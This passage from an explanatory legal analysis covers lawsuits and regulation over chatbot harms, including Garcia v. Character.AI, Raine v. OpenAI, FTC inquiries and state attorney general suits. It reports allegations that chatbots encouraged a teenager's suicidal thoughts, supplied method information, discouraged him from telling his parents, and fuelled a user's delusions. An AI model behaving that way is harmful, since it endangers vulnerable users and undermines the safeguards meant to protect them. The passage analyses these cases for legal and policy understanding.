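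The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this line illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about sycophancy, which is both a result of training and a way of talking. The line is clearer for timers, age checks and reporting buttons. The distinction also gives lawyers a reason to attack the features around the model. A family suing over the rope question would probably have a stronger claim about the missing detector than about the sentence recommending hardware stores.

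Conway also allowed claims that Google was liable for supplying a component and for assisting Character.AI. Goldman fears that any developer that lets others build on its model could face similar claims. The ruling may be narrower, since Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs.

Another claim relied on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online in front of a child under 16. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself count as negligence. This could make the new chatbot laws more important in court. If an operator failed to show a crisis notice that a statute required, the family's lawyer could point to an exact standard. If the statute required only "reasonable measures", the jury would still have to decide what was reasonable.

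The case never reached a jury. According to ABC 17 News, a court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the remaining defendants, who also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreements as "in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. That period ended in April.

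These settlements set no precedent, and their terms were not immediately available. Other judges can still find Conway's ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their son Adam had killed himself that April at 16, and California later named Adam's Law after him. The seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The Raines allege that over months of conversation ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, and discouraged him from telling his parents.

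They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing stopped the conversations. If so, even a high threshold would have flagged his messages many times, and the dispute is mostly about what should happen after a flag. The Raines say that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and could have used it to block these conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

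On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. The company acknowledged that they could become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. That admission helps the Raines show that the risk was real, but to prove negligence they would still need evidence of what OpenAI knew, or should have known, before Adam died.

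In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death. It argued that Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken the company's terms of use, which required a parent's consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing safeguards.

The argument about terms is the weaker one, because companies generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager will ignore the terms. The 100 referrals could help either side. OpenAI can present them as a safeguard that worked repeatedly, while the Raines can ask why the chatbot kept repeating something that plainly wasn't helping. Under a law such as SB 243, which requires companies to report the number of referrals, OpenAI would have counted all 100 without revealing that they went to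 one boy.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered it coordinated with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection, and paused all of them until a new judge took charge. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). In October, lawyers filed four more suits, which they expect to join the group, and the litigation could last for years.

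### When a whole industry is careless

A company in one of these cases might argue that it did what all its competitors did. American courts treat this as evidence of care, but not as proof. The best-known authority is the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* decision. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

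Many chatbots respond to suicidal users with a hotline number. An operator could lose a lawsuit because its chatbot didn't ask whether the user was safe at that moment, even if no company's chatbot asked this. The user's family would have to show that asking was feasible and would probably have helped. The clinicians' ratings in the VERA-MH study would be useful evidence that asking was feasible, but little evidence of whether it would have helped.

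Industry custom can also count against a company that lags behind its competitors, as it would under Colorado's draft rules, and so can the company's own internal policies. Courts generally treat these policies as evidence of what care was possible, but not as the legal standard. Under OpenAI's spec, the assistant should respond to hints such as the rope question, so a lawyer could show the jury both the rule and the chatbot's reply. This risk gives companies another reason to write vaguer specs.

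### Two defences that could end the cases early

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed suits over harmful speech in the media, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech.

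Goldman considers it obvious that strings of words are speech, and the free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis cursory. They may well be right that the output deserves some protection, but that alone would not settle whether a company may leave out an age check. The settlement left these questions open, and they have come up again in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow disputes OpenAI's free-speech defence.

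The other defence is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. OpenAI raised it in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. It fits chatbots poorly because no other person wrote the reply. A company could respond that the model only recombines text from its users and training data, but that argument would make it harder to defend the replies as the company's own protected speech.

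### Public enforcers

The Federal Trade Commission can demand facts without waiting for a death or a trial. In September 2025, it ordered several companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots, under a power that does not require it to accuse anyone. They included Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snapchat and OpenAI, according to VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill (2026), in *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*. The FTC asked how the companies:

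- test for harmful effects after launch;
- reduce harm to children;
- make money from keeping users engaged;
- back up their public claims about safety.

These orders gathered information but imposed no safeguards. A year later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive acts, according to television reports summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). It then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). None of these actions appears to have led to a penalty over how a chatbot treated a vulnerable user.

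The FTC has also given companies a reason to be cautious about safeguards. In July 2026, it proposed a policy stating that developers probably deceive consumers if they secretly steer a model's answers towards goals that users don't expect. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that this could include changes made to comply with state AI laws. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece against the proposal, notes that clear disclosure would avoid liability. An operator that openly explains its crisis protocol should therefore face little legal risk under the policy.

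On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their examples include the company's claims to parents and the app's age rating. A deception case is simpler than a design case in one respect, because the court can compare the product with the company's own words without deciding how safe a chatbot should be. But as with Singapore's information cards, a company could protect itself by promising less.

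### What could a verdict settle?

A trial could reveal facts that no outside tester can get. Lawyers can demand internal messages, test results and the reasons for choosing a threshold, then question the people who chose it. If a company knew that its classifier missed a fifth of users at risk and rejected a better one to avoid annoying customers, a jury could learn that. But much of this may never become public if the parties settle first.

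Courts can also order changes. In April 2026, a California judge made OpenAI keep one user's account locked for about three weeks because his former girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to go much further and stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. It is easy to check whether an account is locked, but the order Florida seeks would require somebody to decide which guardrails are good enough.

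The threat of damages gives every operator a reason to look for dangerous failures before someone sues. But a company can't know in advance what will satisfy a jury. Jurors also see only the person whom the safeguards failed, so they may underestimate the burden of false alerts that a lower threshold would have placed on thousands of other users.

Courts may disagree. Florida and the eight other states are suing in nine state courts, while the California cases continue together. A federal judge has let another wrongful-death suit against OpenAI run alongside them, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). One jury might find a design defective because the chatbot did not alert a parent, and another might blame a different company for an alert that put a child in danger. Appeals courts could eventually settle some legal questions,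 such as whether a chatbot is a product.

Lawsuits are much less likely to produce a test. Each side's experts can choose their own prompts, judges and scoring methods, and the jury only has to decide whether this product was defective and caused this death. Even after a clear verdict against a chatbot that gave harmful replies in 1% of risky conversations, its competitors would not know whether 0.1% was acceptable.
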